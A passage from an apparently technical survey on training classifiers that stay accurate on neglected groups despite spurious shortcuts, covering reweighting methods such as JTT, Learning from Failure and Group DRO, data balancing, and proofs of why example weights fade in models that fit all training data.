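Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) had earlier trained the two models side by side in *Learning from Failure*. They started from the observation that a shortcut does harm only when it is easier to learn than the task. In Colored MNIST, one of their datasets, nearly all handwritten examples of a given digit have the same colour. A model trained on it to name the digit was right on 50.3% of test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a model trained without the correlation. A model trained to name the colour instead was right 99.97% of the time, even though the digit could have served as a shortcut.

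The loss on images that fit the shortcut also fell quickly during training, while the loss on the exceptions first rose and came down only later. Nam and colleagues therefore built a first model that exaggerates whatever it learns early. It trains on the generalised cross-entropy

$$\frac{1-p^{r}}{r}, \qquad 0<r\le 1,$$

where $p$ is the probability it gives to the label. The gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^r$, so this loss favours easy examples, the opposite of focal loss. With $r=0.5$, an example with a probability of 0.95 keeps 97% of its gradient and one with a probability of 0.05 keeps only 22%.

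The second model trains on ordinary cross-entropy, with each example multiplied by

$$w_i = \frac{\ell_i^{\text{first}}}{\ell_i^{\text{first}}+\ell_i^{\text{second}}}.$$

If the first model gives a label a probability of 0.99 and the second gives it 0.8, the factor is 0.04. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.5, the factor is 0.81. The factor depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so it can stay high for an example that the second model has almost fitted.

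When 99.5% of the Colored MNIST training images fitted the shortcut, the method raised accuracy on the unrelated test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which used the colour labels, reached 59.7%. On CelebA, the method raised accuracy on faces that contradict the link between hair colour and gender from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to Group DRO's 83.4%.

Exaggerating the first model's reliance on the shortcut was essential. On Colored MNIST with 99% of images fitting the shortcut, accuracy was 74.0% when the first model used the generalised loss, but 49.9% when it used ordinary cross-entropy, about the same as with no reweighting. An ordinary model learns part of the real task as well as the shortcut, so its mistakes are a less reliable guide to which images are exceptions. JTT uses early stopping to keep its first model reliant on the shortcut.

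### A network that assigns the weights

Adversarially reweighted learning, which Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, introduced, uses a second network in another way. This network, the adversary, takes an example's input and label and outputs a number $f_i$ between 0 and 1. The classifier and the adversary take turns. The classifier changes its parameters to lower the weighted loss, and the adversary changes its own to raise it. Scaled to sum to one, the weights are

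$$q_i = \frac{1}{2n}+\frac{f_i}{2\sum_j f_j}.$$

Every example keeps at least half the weight it would have under average-loss training. The other half of the total weight could still all go to a single example, but in practice the adversary is too simple to do this. Lahoti and colleagues got the best results with a linear adversary, which can raise the weight of a broad region of the data, such as positive examples with a low value of some feature, but cannot easily single out one odd example. Mislabelled examples scattered at random therefore get less weight than under CVaR, though they still do harm.

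Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on three tables of personal data, with race and sex removed: Adult (predicting income), LSAC (law school admission) and COMPAS (reoffending). They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For the worst-off group, the method raised AUC from 0.867 to 0.881 on Adult and from 0.790 to 0.798 on LSAC, but lowered it from 0.674 to 0.658 on COMPAS. A DRO method that targets the largest losses did worse on all three, scoring 0.616 on COMPAS even with its most favourable tuning.

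The adversary can only help groups that can be identified from the input and label. A linear model predicted race with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but 61% on COMPAS, which may explain the failure there. However, these are raw accuracies, and always predicting the largest group also gives high accuracy when that group dominates. Like JTT's first model, the adversary also picked out the rare class. On Adult, it gave high weights to everyone in the high-income class (23% of people), including those the classifier already got right.

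### Where group labels come back in

Neither JTT nor Learning from Failure uses group labels in training, but a user may still need them to choose the stopping time, $\lambda$, the learning rate and the other settings. Researchers usually choose these on a validation set, a separate portion of the data. Liu and colleagues chose theirs by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels on that set.

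Choosing JTT's settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, lowered its worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. That is about the same as the 60.0% and 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues got from average-loss training. Learning from Failure did worse, falling to 44.1% and 24.4%. Choosing by average accuracy tends to favour longer training and weaker regularisation, which suit the majority.

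Average-loss training also benefits from group labels on the validation set, so a fair test has to remove them for every method. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) did this on the same four datasets. Without these labels, mean worst-group accuracy fell from 74.1% to 54.4% for JTT and from 73.5% to 57.9% for average-loss training, so JTT went from slightly better to slightly worse. Group DRO fell from 80.5% to 65.6%, even though it still had group labels on the whole training set. That is below the 73.5% that average-loss training reached with group labels only on the validation set. On these benchmarks, group labels seem to be more valuable for choosing a model than for training it.

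JTT does not need many labels. With a tenth of the usual validation set on Waterbirds, or 119 images, it still reached 86.9%, though with a twentieth it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 labelled faces were enough, far fewer than the 162,770 images in the training set. Needing fewer labels does not help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is, because they would not know which groups to label. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) points out that JTT uses these labels only to select settings, whereas other methods train on them to infer the missing labels.

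Attempts to do without group labels altogether have partly succeeded. *Just Mix Once* (2022), which proposes a related method, reports a loss of only about 5% on Waterbirds against fully tuned JTT when the model is chosen by average accuracy alone. However, it tried stopping times of 20, 40 and 60 epochs, a range that includes the values already found to work by tuning with group labels. Learning from Failure has no obvious default setting either. Its best exponent ranged from 0.1 to 0.95 across six datasets in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024).

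Another option is to change the validation measure. The benchmark *Change is Hard* (2023) uses worst-class accuracy when the groups are unknown. This can work if the neglected group belongs to a class with low overall accuracy, but it can easily miss a small group inside a large class, such as landbirds on water. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) divides the validation set by label and by the prediction of a deliberately biased model, and weights the parts equally. The parts where label and prediction disagree serve as proxies for the neglected groups. If the biased model has learned the wrong shortcut, however, the error affects both training and validation.

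Adversarially reweighted learning comes closest to needing no group labels, because Lahoti and colleagues chose its settings by overall AUC. But its gains for the worst-off group were small and were measured with small networks on tabular data.

### Balancing the data instead

JTT's error sets contain a large share of rare-class examples, so the first model may be unnecessary. Class balancing needs only the class labels, which every classification dataset has. Idrissi and colleagues compared reweighting, which samples the rare class more often so that each class appears equally often in training, with subsampling, which discards examples until every class is as small as the smallest. They also tested both methods with groups in place of classes. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and used group labels on the validation set to choose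 between them. The first five columns of figures show worst-group accuracy, and the last shows how the average changes when the settings are chosen by average validation accuracy instead.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Change without validation group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | −15.6 |
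| JTT | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | −19.7 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | −13.1 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | −24.4 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | −17.2 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | −10.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | −14.9 |

Class reweighting did at least as well as JTT on all four datasets, within the noise between runs, and its epochs took about half as long. JTT clearly beat average-loss training only on CivilComments, where its error set was nearly the same as the toxic class. Class reweighting got the same gain there without a first model.

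More surprisingly, average-loss training reached 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 47.2% in the original JTT experiments. Both teams selected models by worst-group validation accuracy, but Idrissi and colleagues searched over many more learning rates, penalties and batch sizes. Most of JTT's published gain on CelebA therefore seems to depend on a poorly tuned baseline. The comparison may be slightly unfair to JTT, because it has six settings to tune and average-loss training has four, so 50 random combinations explore JTT's options less thoroughly. JTT's CelebA result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

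Simple balancing succeeded except on MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 78.0% and no other method exceeded 70%. Group subsampling removes the negation shortcut by discarding most of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is too mild to justify this, since few sentences contain a negation.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Even a full set of group labels helps only if the groups are suitable. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested four methods that train with group labels, including Group DRO, on versions of MNIST, CelebA, chest X-rays and online comments. Some ways of dividing the data gave much better results than average-loss training, and others gave worse results. The main tests left out methods such as JTT, but Alloula and colleagues point out that methods without group labels often infer groups, so the choice of groups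 matters for them too.

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, built a harder image test from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They cut out objects and pasted them at different sizes, in the centre or a corner, onto either their own background or a random one. 80% of the training images were easy combinations, with a larger object on its own background. On the hardest combinations, small and medium objects on random backgrounds, JTT scored 46.5%, compared with 57.6% for average-loss training. JTT also lost 14 points on the easy images. Fatima and colleagues suggest that the repeated images made the task harder to learn. Another possible reason is that, with many classes, a briefly trained model makes many mistakes unrelated to the background. The network was a ResNet-50, which is small and old by the standards of 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how JTT performs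 on current large models.

A model's mistakes also do not show what the neglected examples have in common. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) therefore defines the groups by explicit rules. A language model proposes surface patterns in the text, such as a certain word. Ravuru and Srivastava then edit each pattern out of some examples and keep the patterns whose removal changes the classifier's predictions. On CivilComments, retraining the final layer with these groups matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy of the same kind of retraining with hand-labelled groups.

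*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also concludes that the balance between groups explains most of the gains from methods that retrain only a network's final layer. One such method, Automatic Feature Reweighting, replaces JTT's error set with weights that fall smoothly as the first model's confidence in the label rises.

Simple balancing also has problems. In CelebA, only 5.7% of the blond faces are men, so equal class weights raise blond men's share of the training weight only from 0.9% to 2.9%. Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, found that class reweighting on CelebA and CivilComments helped early in training, but worst-group accuracy later collapsed. Zhang attributes this to overfitting on the smallest group within the rare class. Class subsampling was more stable on both datasets, although it had been the worst method on CivilComments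 in the 2021 comparison. A mixture of the two, which discards some of the large class and reweights the remaining data, did better than either on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

Idrissi and colleagues had seen a similar dependence on early stopping. When they allowed only models with weak regularisation and no early stopping, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 9.9 points for JTT, 10.3 for Group DRO and 12 for group reweighting. The drop was only 1.5 points for group subsampling, which removes examples instead of changing their weights.

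## Experiments in which the weights stopped mattering

The poor results of reweighting without early stopping fit an earlier finding. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to fit all their training data under very different example weights, and the finished models were hard to tell apart.

### Cats against dogs

Byrd and Lipton used the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. At either extreme, the favoured class holds 99.6% of the total weight. They trained a small convolutional network for 1,000 epochs with each weighting and repeated each run with nine random seeds.

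The main measure was the share of test images that the network classified as dogs. Early in training, this share followed the weights closely, but the differences between weightings then shrank, and by the end the share had no clear relation to the weights. Test accuracy was between 80% and 85% for every weighting. The weights also stopped mattering on images from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, such as frogs and trucks, which the network had never seen and had to classify as cats or dogs.

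The differently weighted models also largely agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of them agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models trained with the same weighting but different seeds. This comparison is not quite fair, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine seeds before comparing the weightings, which removes much of the randomness between runs. Majority votes from models with identical weightings might well agree more than 82% of the time. Changing the weights therefore seems to have altered the predictions no more than changing the seed did, though a small effect could remain.

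The weights might have made little difference only because cats and dogs are distinct, so that the best classifier is the same whatever the weights. To test this, Byrd and Lipton flipped the labels of 5% of the training images in each class. No classifier can predict such flips on new data, but the network could still fit them all in training, and the weights again made little difference.

The effect of the weights faded slowly, and kept fading well after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning, the effect of the most extreme weightings took over 100 epochs to settle. BERT is usually trained for three or four epochs on such a task, so weights can still matter a good deal in ordinary use.

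Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights of up to 128:1, 500 epochs and three seeds. By around epoch 230, the share of images classified as dogs had converged to about one half for every weighting. Vo also trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on points arranged in interlocking crescents, which no straight line can separate. After 10,000 epochs, the weights still affected the linear classifier's boundary but not that of the network, which could separate the crescents. Long training therefore removes the effect of the weights only when the model can also fit the data.

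### Why the weights help early

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied how the weights affect training before they stop mattering. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and the common digits from the rare ones by step 150. It began to tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70.

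A simplified model gave the same pattern. It replaces the network with a product of two matrices and cross-entropy with squared error. The time it needs to learn a distinction between classes is inversely proportional to a number $\sigma$ that measures how strongly the distinction appears in the training labels. If the common classes have $R$ times as many examples as the rare ones, then

$$\frac{\text{time to separate the rare classes}}{\text{time to separate the common classes}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{common}}}{\sigma_{\text{rare}}} = \sqrt{R}.$$

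With $R=10$, the rare classes take about 3.2 times as long to learn. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its size makes the times equal. The end state is the same with or without these weights, because the model has enough capacity to fit every label exactly. The model has no input images, however, so it can explain the order of learning but not accuracy on new examples.

### Penalties, dropout and missing images

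Byrd and Lipton tested whether common regularisation methods would preserve the effect of the weights. L2 regularisation discourages large parameters by adding $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. With $\lambda=0.001$, the weights still had some effect after 1,000 epochs. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each training step, did not preserve their effect. Byrd and Lipton had expected this contrast because dropout does not penalise the large parameters that a network needs to bring cross-entropy close to zero.

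Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using the average and spread of each batch, also seemed to preserve some of the weights' effect. After 1,000 epochs, the weights still affected a residual network (a deeper design with shortcut connections between layers) trained with batch normalisation, but not one trained without it. The reason is unclear, because the networks with batch normalisation still had large parameters in their final layer.

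Relying on L2 regularisation to make the weights matter is awkward because the effect of a 10:1 weighting then depends on $\lambda$, and the reasons for choosing 10:1 don't indicate what $\lambda$ should be. L2 regularisation may also fail when the classes are imbalanced, which is when weighting is most needed. Vo found that it restored part of the weighting's effect when the classes were the same size but did nothing when one had up to 16 times as many images as the other. Vo suspects that the results differed because the total number of training images differed, but did not test this.

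When Byrd and Lipton discarded some of the images in one class, the network classified more test images as the other class, and the effect lasted. Upweighting the remaining images to give both classes the same total weight did not restore the balance.

### Group DRO with and without regularisation

These experiments used fixed weights. Group DRO changes its weights during training, so it might have avoided the problem. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in 2019, first with standard regularisation and then with two changes that stopped the models from fitting all the training data. One was a stronger L2 penalty, with $\lambda$ raised from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping, after one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

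| Regularisation | Dataset | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

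With standard regularisation, Group DRO and average-loss training both reached at least 99% training accuracy on every group, and Sagawa and colleagues concluded that Group DRO did no better on the worst group at test time. This is true of CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds Group DRO was 17 points better. The standard errors they give elsewhere for this group are one to two points, so the gap is too large to come from the choice of test images, although it may include some variation between training runs. Sagawa and colleagues do not explain the gap. Perhaps 300 epochs were too few for the early effect of the weights to disappear. Batch normalisation might also have preserved that effect, but the CelebA models used it too and showed no gap.

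Regularisation alone did not help the worst group. With the strong L2 penalty, average-loss training fitted only 35.7% of the worst group's training images on Waterbirds and 40.4% on CelebA, while Group DRO fitted 97.5% and 93.4%. A model that cannot fit every training example must misclassify some, and the weights then influence which group those errors fall in. The penalty also brought training and test accuracy closer together, so a good fit on a small group carried over better to new images. On MultiNLI, stronger L2 penalties gave no improvement, and only early stopping worked.

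The gains look largest when compared with average-loss training under the same regularisation, which makes average-loss training perform worse. On Waterbirds, Group DRO with the strong penalty was 63 points better than average-loss training with that penalty, but only 25 points better than average-loss training with standard settings. In the wider search by Idrissi and colleagues, the gap was under two points on Waterbirds and about seven on CelebA, but more than ten on MultiNLI.

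Group DRO also worked with imperfect groups. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick and added four attributes unrelated to the shortcut, such as glasses, producing 64 groups instead of four. With a strong L2 penalty, worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups.

### Allowing for the size of a group

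Even with a strong L2 penalty, small groups overfit more than large ones. On Waterbirds, Group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test on the smallest group but by only 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

Here $L_g$ is the average training loss of group $g$, $n_g$ is its size, and $C$ is a constant chosen on the validation set. The best value on Waterbirds was $C=2$, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. If the two groups end up with the same adjusted loss, the smaller one has an actual training loss 0.23 lower, which allows for a larger increase in its loss on new images.

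The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting $C$ to 4 made the model perform worse on the large groups than on the small ones.

The adjustment still needs regularisation. When every group's training loss is zero, the objective reaches its minimum, $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ for the smallest group. All models that interpolate the data therefore minimise the objective equally well, including those that rely on the shortcut.

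Choosing $C$, $\lambda$ and the stopping time was also easier on Waterbirds than usual, because Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds for each kind of bird in the validation set, as in the test set. They acknowledge that tuning on a skewed validation set would be noisier. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, kept the shortcut in a small validation set as well as in the training data. They found that the validation set had too few minority examples to choose models or tune their settings reliably.

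### Larger models with the same weights

If the problem is that the model fits every training example, making it larger should have a similar effect to weakening its regularisation. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in 2020 by varying the width of a small residual network trained on CelebA, with examples weighted so that every group had the same total weight. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training images and 25.6% of its test images. The widest networks fitted the training data perfectly but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group's test images. Average test error fell as width increased.

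They obtained a similar result on Waterbirds with a linear classifier trained on random combinations of a pretrained network's outputs. With 90 combinations, the worst-group test error was 26.6%. With enough combinations to fit all the training data, the error was never below 42.4%.

They attribute this to the tendency of training to memorise as few examples as possible. If a classifier using the birds' own features got 10% of the images in every Waterbirds group wrong, it would have to memorise about 480 images to fit the whole training set. A classifier using the background would have to memorise only the 240 images whose background is misleading (184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land). Upweighting those 240 images does not change how many must be memorised.

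To test the explanation, Sagawa and colleagues generated artificial data with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in groups where the shortcut worked. The shortcut was also much less noisy than the real features. Large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, while the best small model had 28.5%. When the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise, or made all the groups the same size, the harm from model size disappeared and a large model did best. This is good evidence for the explanation, at least in data where the researchers control everything else.

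### Evidence of memorised examples

In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) looked for memorised examples inside a network trained on CelebA with equal example weights. For each of 100 blond men and 100 people from the other groups, they removed neurons until the network changed its answer for that person, choosing neurons that mattered little for a random batch of other images. This generally took fewer removals for the blond men. In about 75% of cases, removing the neurons tied to a blond man improved test accuracy on the worst group, as one would expect if those neurons stored one training image and interfered with classifying others.

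They then trained a network designed to keep memorisation in separate neurons. In one layer, every example used the same fifth of the neurons, plus its own random selection from the rest. Worst-group accuracy levelled off at about 45% with all of an example's neurons active, but was about 80% with only the shared neurons active. Both figures come from the same trained network, so they are fairly direct evidence that memorisation harms the small group. They are weaker evidence for the method as a remedy, because Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% on CelebA by carefully tuning average-loss training.

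*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern on Waterbirds. Switching off up to three neurons changed training accuracy by as much as 11.96 points on the two small groups but by at most 2.15 points on the two large ones. However, the network was far from interpolating, since it correctly classified only 47.8% of the training images of landbirds on water and 69.6% of those of waterbirds on land. It was probably uncertain about many of these images, so almost any damage would change more predictions there than in groups with 97% accuracy. Test accuracy on the small groups changed less than training accuracy, which does suggest some memorisation.

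### Removing examples instead of weighting them

If a model learns the solution that needs the least memorising, removing examples should work better than weighting them. Cutting each of the four Waterbirds groups to 56 images leaves 224. The background is now misleading for half of them, so a classifier that relied on it would have to memorise 112 images. A classifier that relied on the birds' features, and again got 10% wrong, would have to memorise about 22.

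Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that large models trained with group subsampling did well on the worst group. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with group weights. Their average errors were similar, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Larger models had lower worst-group error than smaller ones with subsampling, but higher worst-group error with weights.

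The settings that Idrissi and colleagues selected on Waterbirds also show this difference. The best group-reweighting models stopped training after about 3 epochs and the best Group DRO models after about 6, both with the strongest L2 penalty in the search. The best group-subsampling models trained for 175 epochs on average, with a penalty 100 times weaker.

Idrissi and colleagues point out that reweighting by random sampling partly amounts to subsampling if training stops early. If an epoch is 4,795 draws, after three epochs the model has trained on each waterbird on land about 64 times but has never trained on about 36% of the landbirds on land. Part of the benefit credited to weights may therefore come from leaving examples out.

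Subsampling to balance classes instead of groups can also shrink a group that is already small. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that class subsampling helped on CelebA but hurt on Waterbirds. Landbirds are the larger class in Waterbirds, so balancing the classes removes about 70% of them and cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. In CelebA the rare group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all of its images.

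LaBonte and colleagues also found that larger models are not always worse for small groups. They fine-tuned pretrained image and text networks with 3.4 to 101 million parameters, small by current standards, until the networks had nearly converged. With a suitable form of class balancing, larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy, with gains of as much as 12 points among networks that fit every training example. On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy kept rising well past the size at which networks could fit every example, while on CivilComments it fell slightly. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger networks did no better or did worse.

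These results are consistent with the memorisation explanation. If pretraining has already taught a network to recognise birds well, using the birds' features leaves few images to memorise, so relying on the background reduces memorisation by less. LaBonte and colleagues mention a related possibility, that the shortcut is not much more informative than the real features in these datasets, but did not test it.

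## Why the weights drop out of the final model

A model that interpolates the data has zero loss on every example, so its weighted loss is zero whatever the weights are. No model can do better, because losses and weights are never negative. If every weight is positive, the weighted loss is zero only when every example has zero loss. The best models under any positive weighting are therefore the same, the models that interpolate the data.

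An overparameterised model can usually fit the training data exactly in infinitely many ways, all with the same weighted loss. The solution that training finds depends on the initial parameters and the steps taken from there. The example weights could affect the final model by changing those steps, but for linear models and some very wide networks, gradient descent provably reaches the same solution under a wide range of weights.

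Statisticians developed example weights to estimate a model's loss on test data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the usual weight as the ratio of an example's probability in the test data to its probability in the training data. The weighted average training loss of any fixed model is then an unbiased estimate of its loss on the test data. This is still true of large models, but it doesn't help to choose between models that all have a training loss of zero.

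The weights do matter when a model cannot fit every example. Suppose two examples have targets 1 and −1, with weights $q_1$ and $q_2$ that sum to 1, and the model can only output a constant $c$. The weighted squared loss $q_1(c-1)^2+q_2(c+1)^2$ is lowest at $c=q_1-q_2$, the weighted mean of the targets. Equal weights give $c=0$, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give $c=0.8$. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies a more realistic case, in which the retrained part of the network has fewer parameters than there are examples.

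### The proof for squared loss

Zhai and colleagues, in their 2022 work on reweighting, give a simple proof for linear models. The model predicts $\langle\theta,x\rangle$, the sum of the input's features multiplied by the parameters, and has more parameters than there are examples. The loss on an example is half the squared error. With a learning rate $h$, gradient descent makes the update

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-h\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{(t)}\left(\langle\theta^{(t)},x_i\rangle-y_i\right)x_i.$$

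The weights $q_i^{(t)}$ may change at every step, but they only affect how much of each input the update adds to the parameters. Every update is a sum of multiples of the inputs, so the total change $\theta^{(t)}-\theta^{(0)}$ always lies in the span of the inputs, which is the set of all such sums.

Training can reach only one interpolating solution this way. Suppose there were two, and let $v$ be the difference between them. Both give the same prediction on every training example, so $\langle v,x_i\rangle=0$ for every $i$. But $v$ is a sum of multiples of the $x_i$, so $\langle v,v\rangle=0$. Therefore $v=0$, and the two solutions are the same.

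If the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a sum of multiples of the others, such a solution $\theta^*$ exists for any targets. There is also a number $s>0$, the smallest singular value of the input matrix, such that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\langle\theta^{(t)}-\theta^*,x_i\right\rangle^2\ \ge\ s^2\,\|\theta^{(t)}-\theta^*\|^2.$$

The left-hand side is the sum of squared training errors. If training drives it to zero, the parameters must converge to $\theta^*$, which depends on the starting point and the data but not on the weights.

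For example, suppose the inputs are $x_1=(1,0,1)$ and $x_2=(0,1,1)$ with targets 1 and −1, and training starts from zero. Every point that training can reach has the form $ax_1+bx_2=(a,b,a+b)$. Such a point interpolates the data only if $2a+b=1$ and $a+2b=-1$, so $a=1$, $b=-1$ and the solution is $(1,-1,0)$. The table shows the parameters during training with $h=0.5$.

| Steps | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
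|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.25, −0.25, 0) | (0.45, −0.05, 0.40) | (0.05, −0.45, −0.40) |
| 10 | (0.94, −0.94, 0) | (0.74, −0.52, 0.22) | (0.52, −0.74, −0.22) |
| 100 | (1.00, −1.00, 0) | (1.00, −1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, −1.00, 0.00) |

The weights make a large difference at first. After one step with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the model predicts 0.35 for the second example, whose target is −1. After 100 steps the three models are almost identical.

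The parameters $(1-u,-1-u,u)$ fit both examples for any number $u$. Their squared length is $2+3u^2$, which is smallest at $u=0$, so training from zero has found the shortest solution. In general, gradient descent on squared loss finds the shortest solution when it starts from zero.

Removing an example, unlike giving it a small weight, changes the final model. Without $x_1$, training can only reach multiples of $x_2$ and ends at $(0,-0.5,-0.5)$, which predicts −0.5 for $x_1$ instead of 1. This fits the experiments in which discarding images had a lasting effect that reweighting the remaining ones did not undo.

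### Classification and the maximum margin

Unlike squared loss, cross-entropy can approach zero but never reach it. With labels $y_i$ of 1 or −1 and a linear model, the cross-entropy is the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-m_i})$, where $m_i=y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle$ is positive when the model classifies example $i$ correctly. If the model classifies every example correctly, doubling all the parameters lowers the loss without changing any classification. The parameters therefore grow without limit, and only their direction can converge.

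Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out that direction for data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. They proved that

$$\theta^{(t)}=\hat\theta\ln t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\|\theta\|^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i,$$

where $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\ln t$. The vector $\hat\theta$ gives the maximum-margin classifier, the separating classifier whose distance to the nearest training example is greatest. That distance is the smallest $m_i$ divided by the length of $\theta$, so keeping every $m_i$ at 1 or more with the shortest possible $\theta$ makes it as large as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to the shortest solution in regression, since each picks out one of the infinitely many models that fit the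 data.

The proof relies on how quickly the loss falls. When $m_i$ is large, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m_i}$, and the example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $q_ie^{-m_i}$. With equal weights, an example with $m_i=10$ contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with $m_i=20$. As the parameters grow, the gaps between the $m_i$ grow too, until almost all of the gradient comes from the examples nearest the boundary, known as support vectors. The final direction is a sum of positive multiples of these examples, which is the condition that characterises the maximum-margin classifier.

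A weight has the same effect on the pull as a fixed change in $m_i$, because

$$q_ie^{-m_i}=e^{-(m_i-\ln q_i)}.$$

Giving one example 256 times the weight of another is like lowering its $m_i$ by $\ln 256\approx5.5$, which matters a lot when $m_i$ is 5 but very little when it is 500.

Giving an example a whole-number weight, such as 3, is the same as including it three times, and extra copies don't change the distance from any boundary to the nearest example. The maximum-margin classifier is therefore the same with or without them, and Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies directly to the dataset with copies. The argument also covers fractional weights, because multiplying them all by a common denominator makes them whole and has the same effect as changing the learning rate. Byrd and Lipton designed their experiments on cats and dogs with this property of the margin in mind.

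### How slowly the effect fades

Consider a classifier on a line with one positive example at 1 and one negative example at −1. The boundary can be anywhere between them, and the maximum-margin boundary is the midpoint, 0. Let the positive example have 256 times the weight of the negative one. With the loss $e^{-m}$, very small steps and all parameters starting at zero, the boundary after a training time $t$ (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate) is

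$$-\frac{\ln(1+2q_1t)-\ln(1+2q_2t)}{\ln(1+2q_1t)+\ln(1+2q_2t)},$$

where $q_1=256/257$ and $q_2=1/257$.

| Training time | Boundary |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.95 |
| 1,000 | −0.56 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.24 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | −0.11 |

The boundary starts almost touching the negative example and drifts towards the midpoint, but it is still visibly off-centre after a training time of a trillion. With equal weights it would be at the midpoint from the start. The weights have no effect in the limit, but a linear classifier may never get near it.

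Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a general result of this kind. They assume that the weights are fixed and lie between $1/M$ and $M$ before rescaling to sum to one. Up to a constant factor, the distance between the classifier's direction and the maximum-margin direction is then at most

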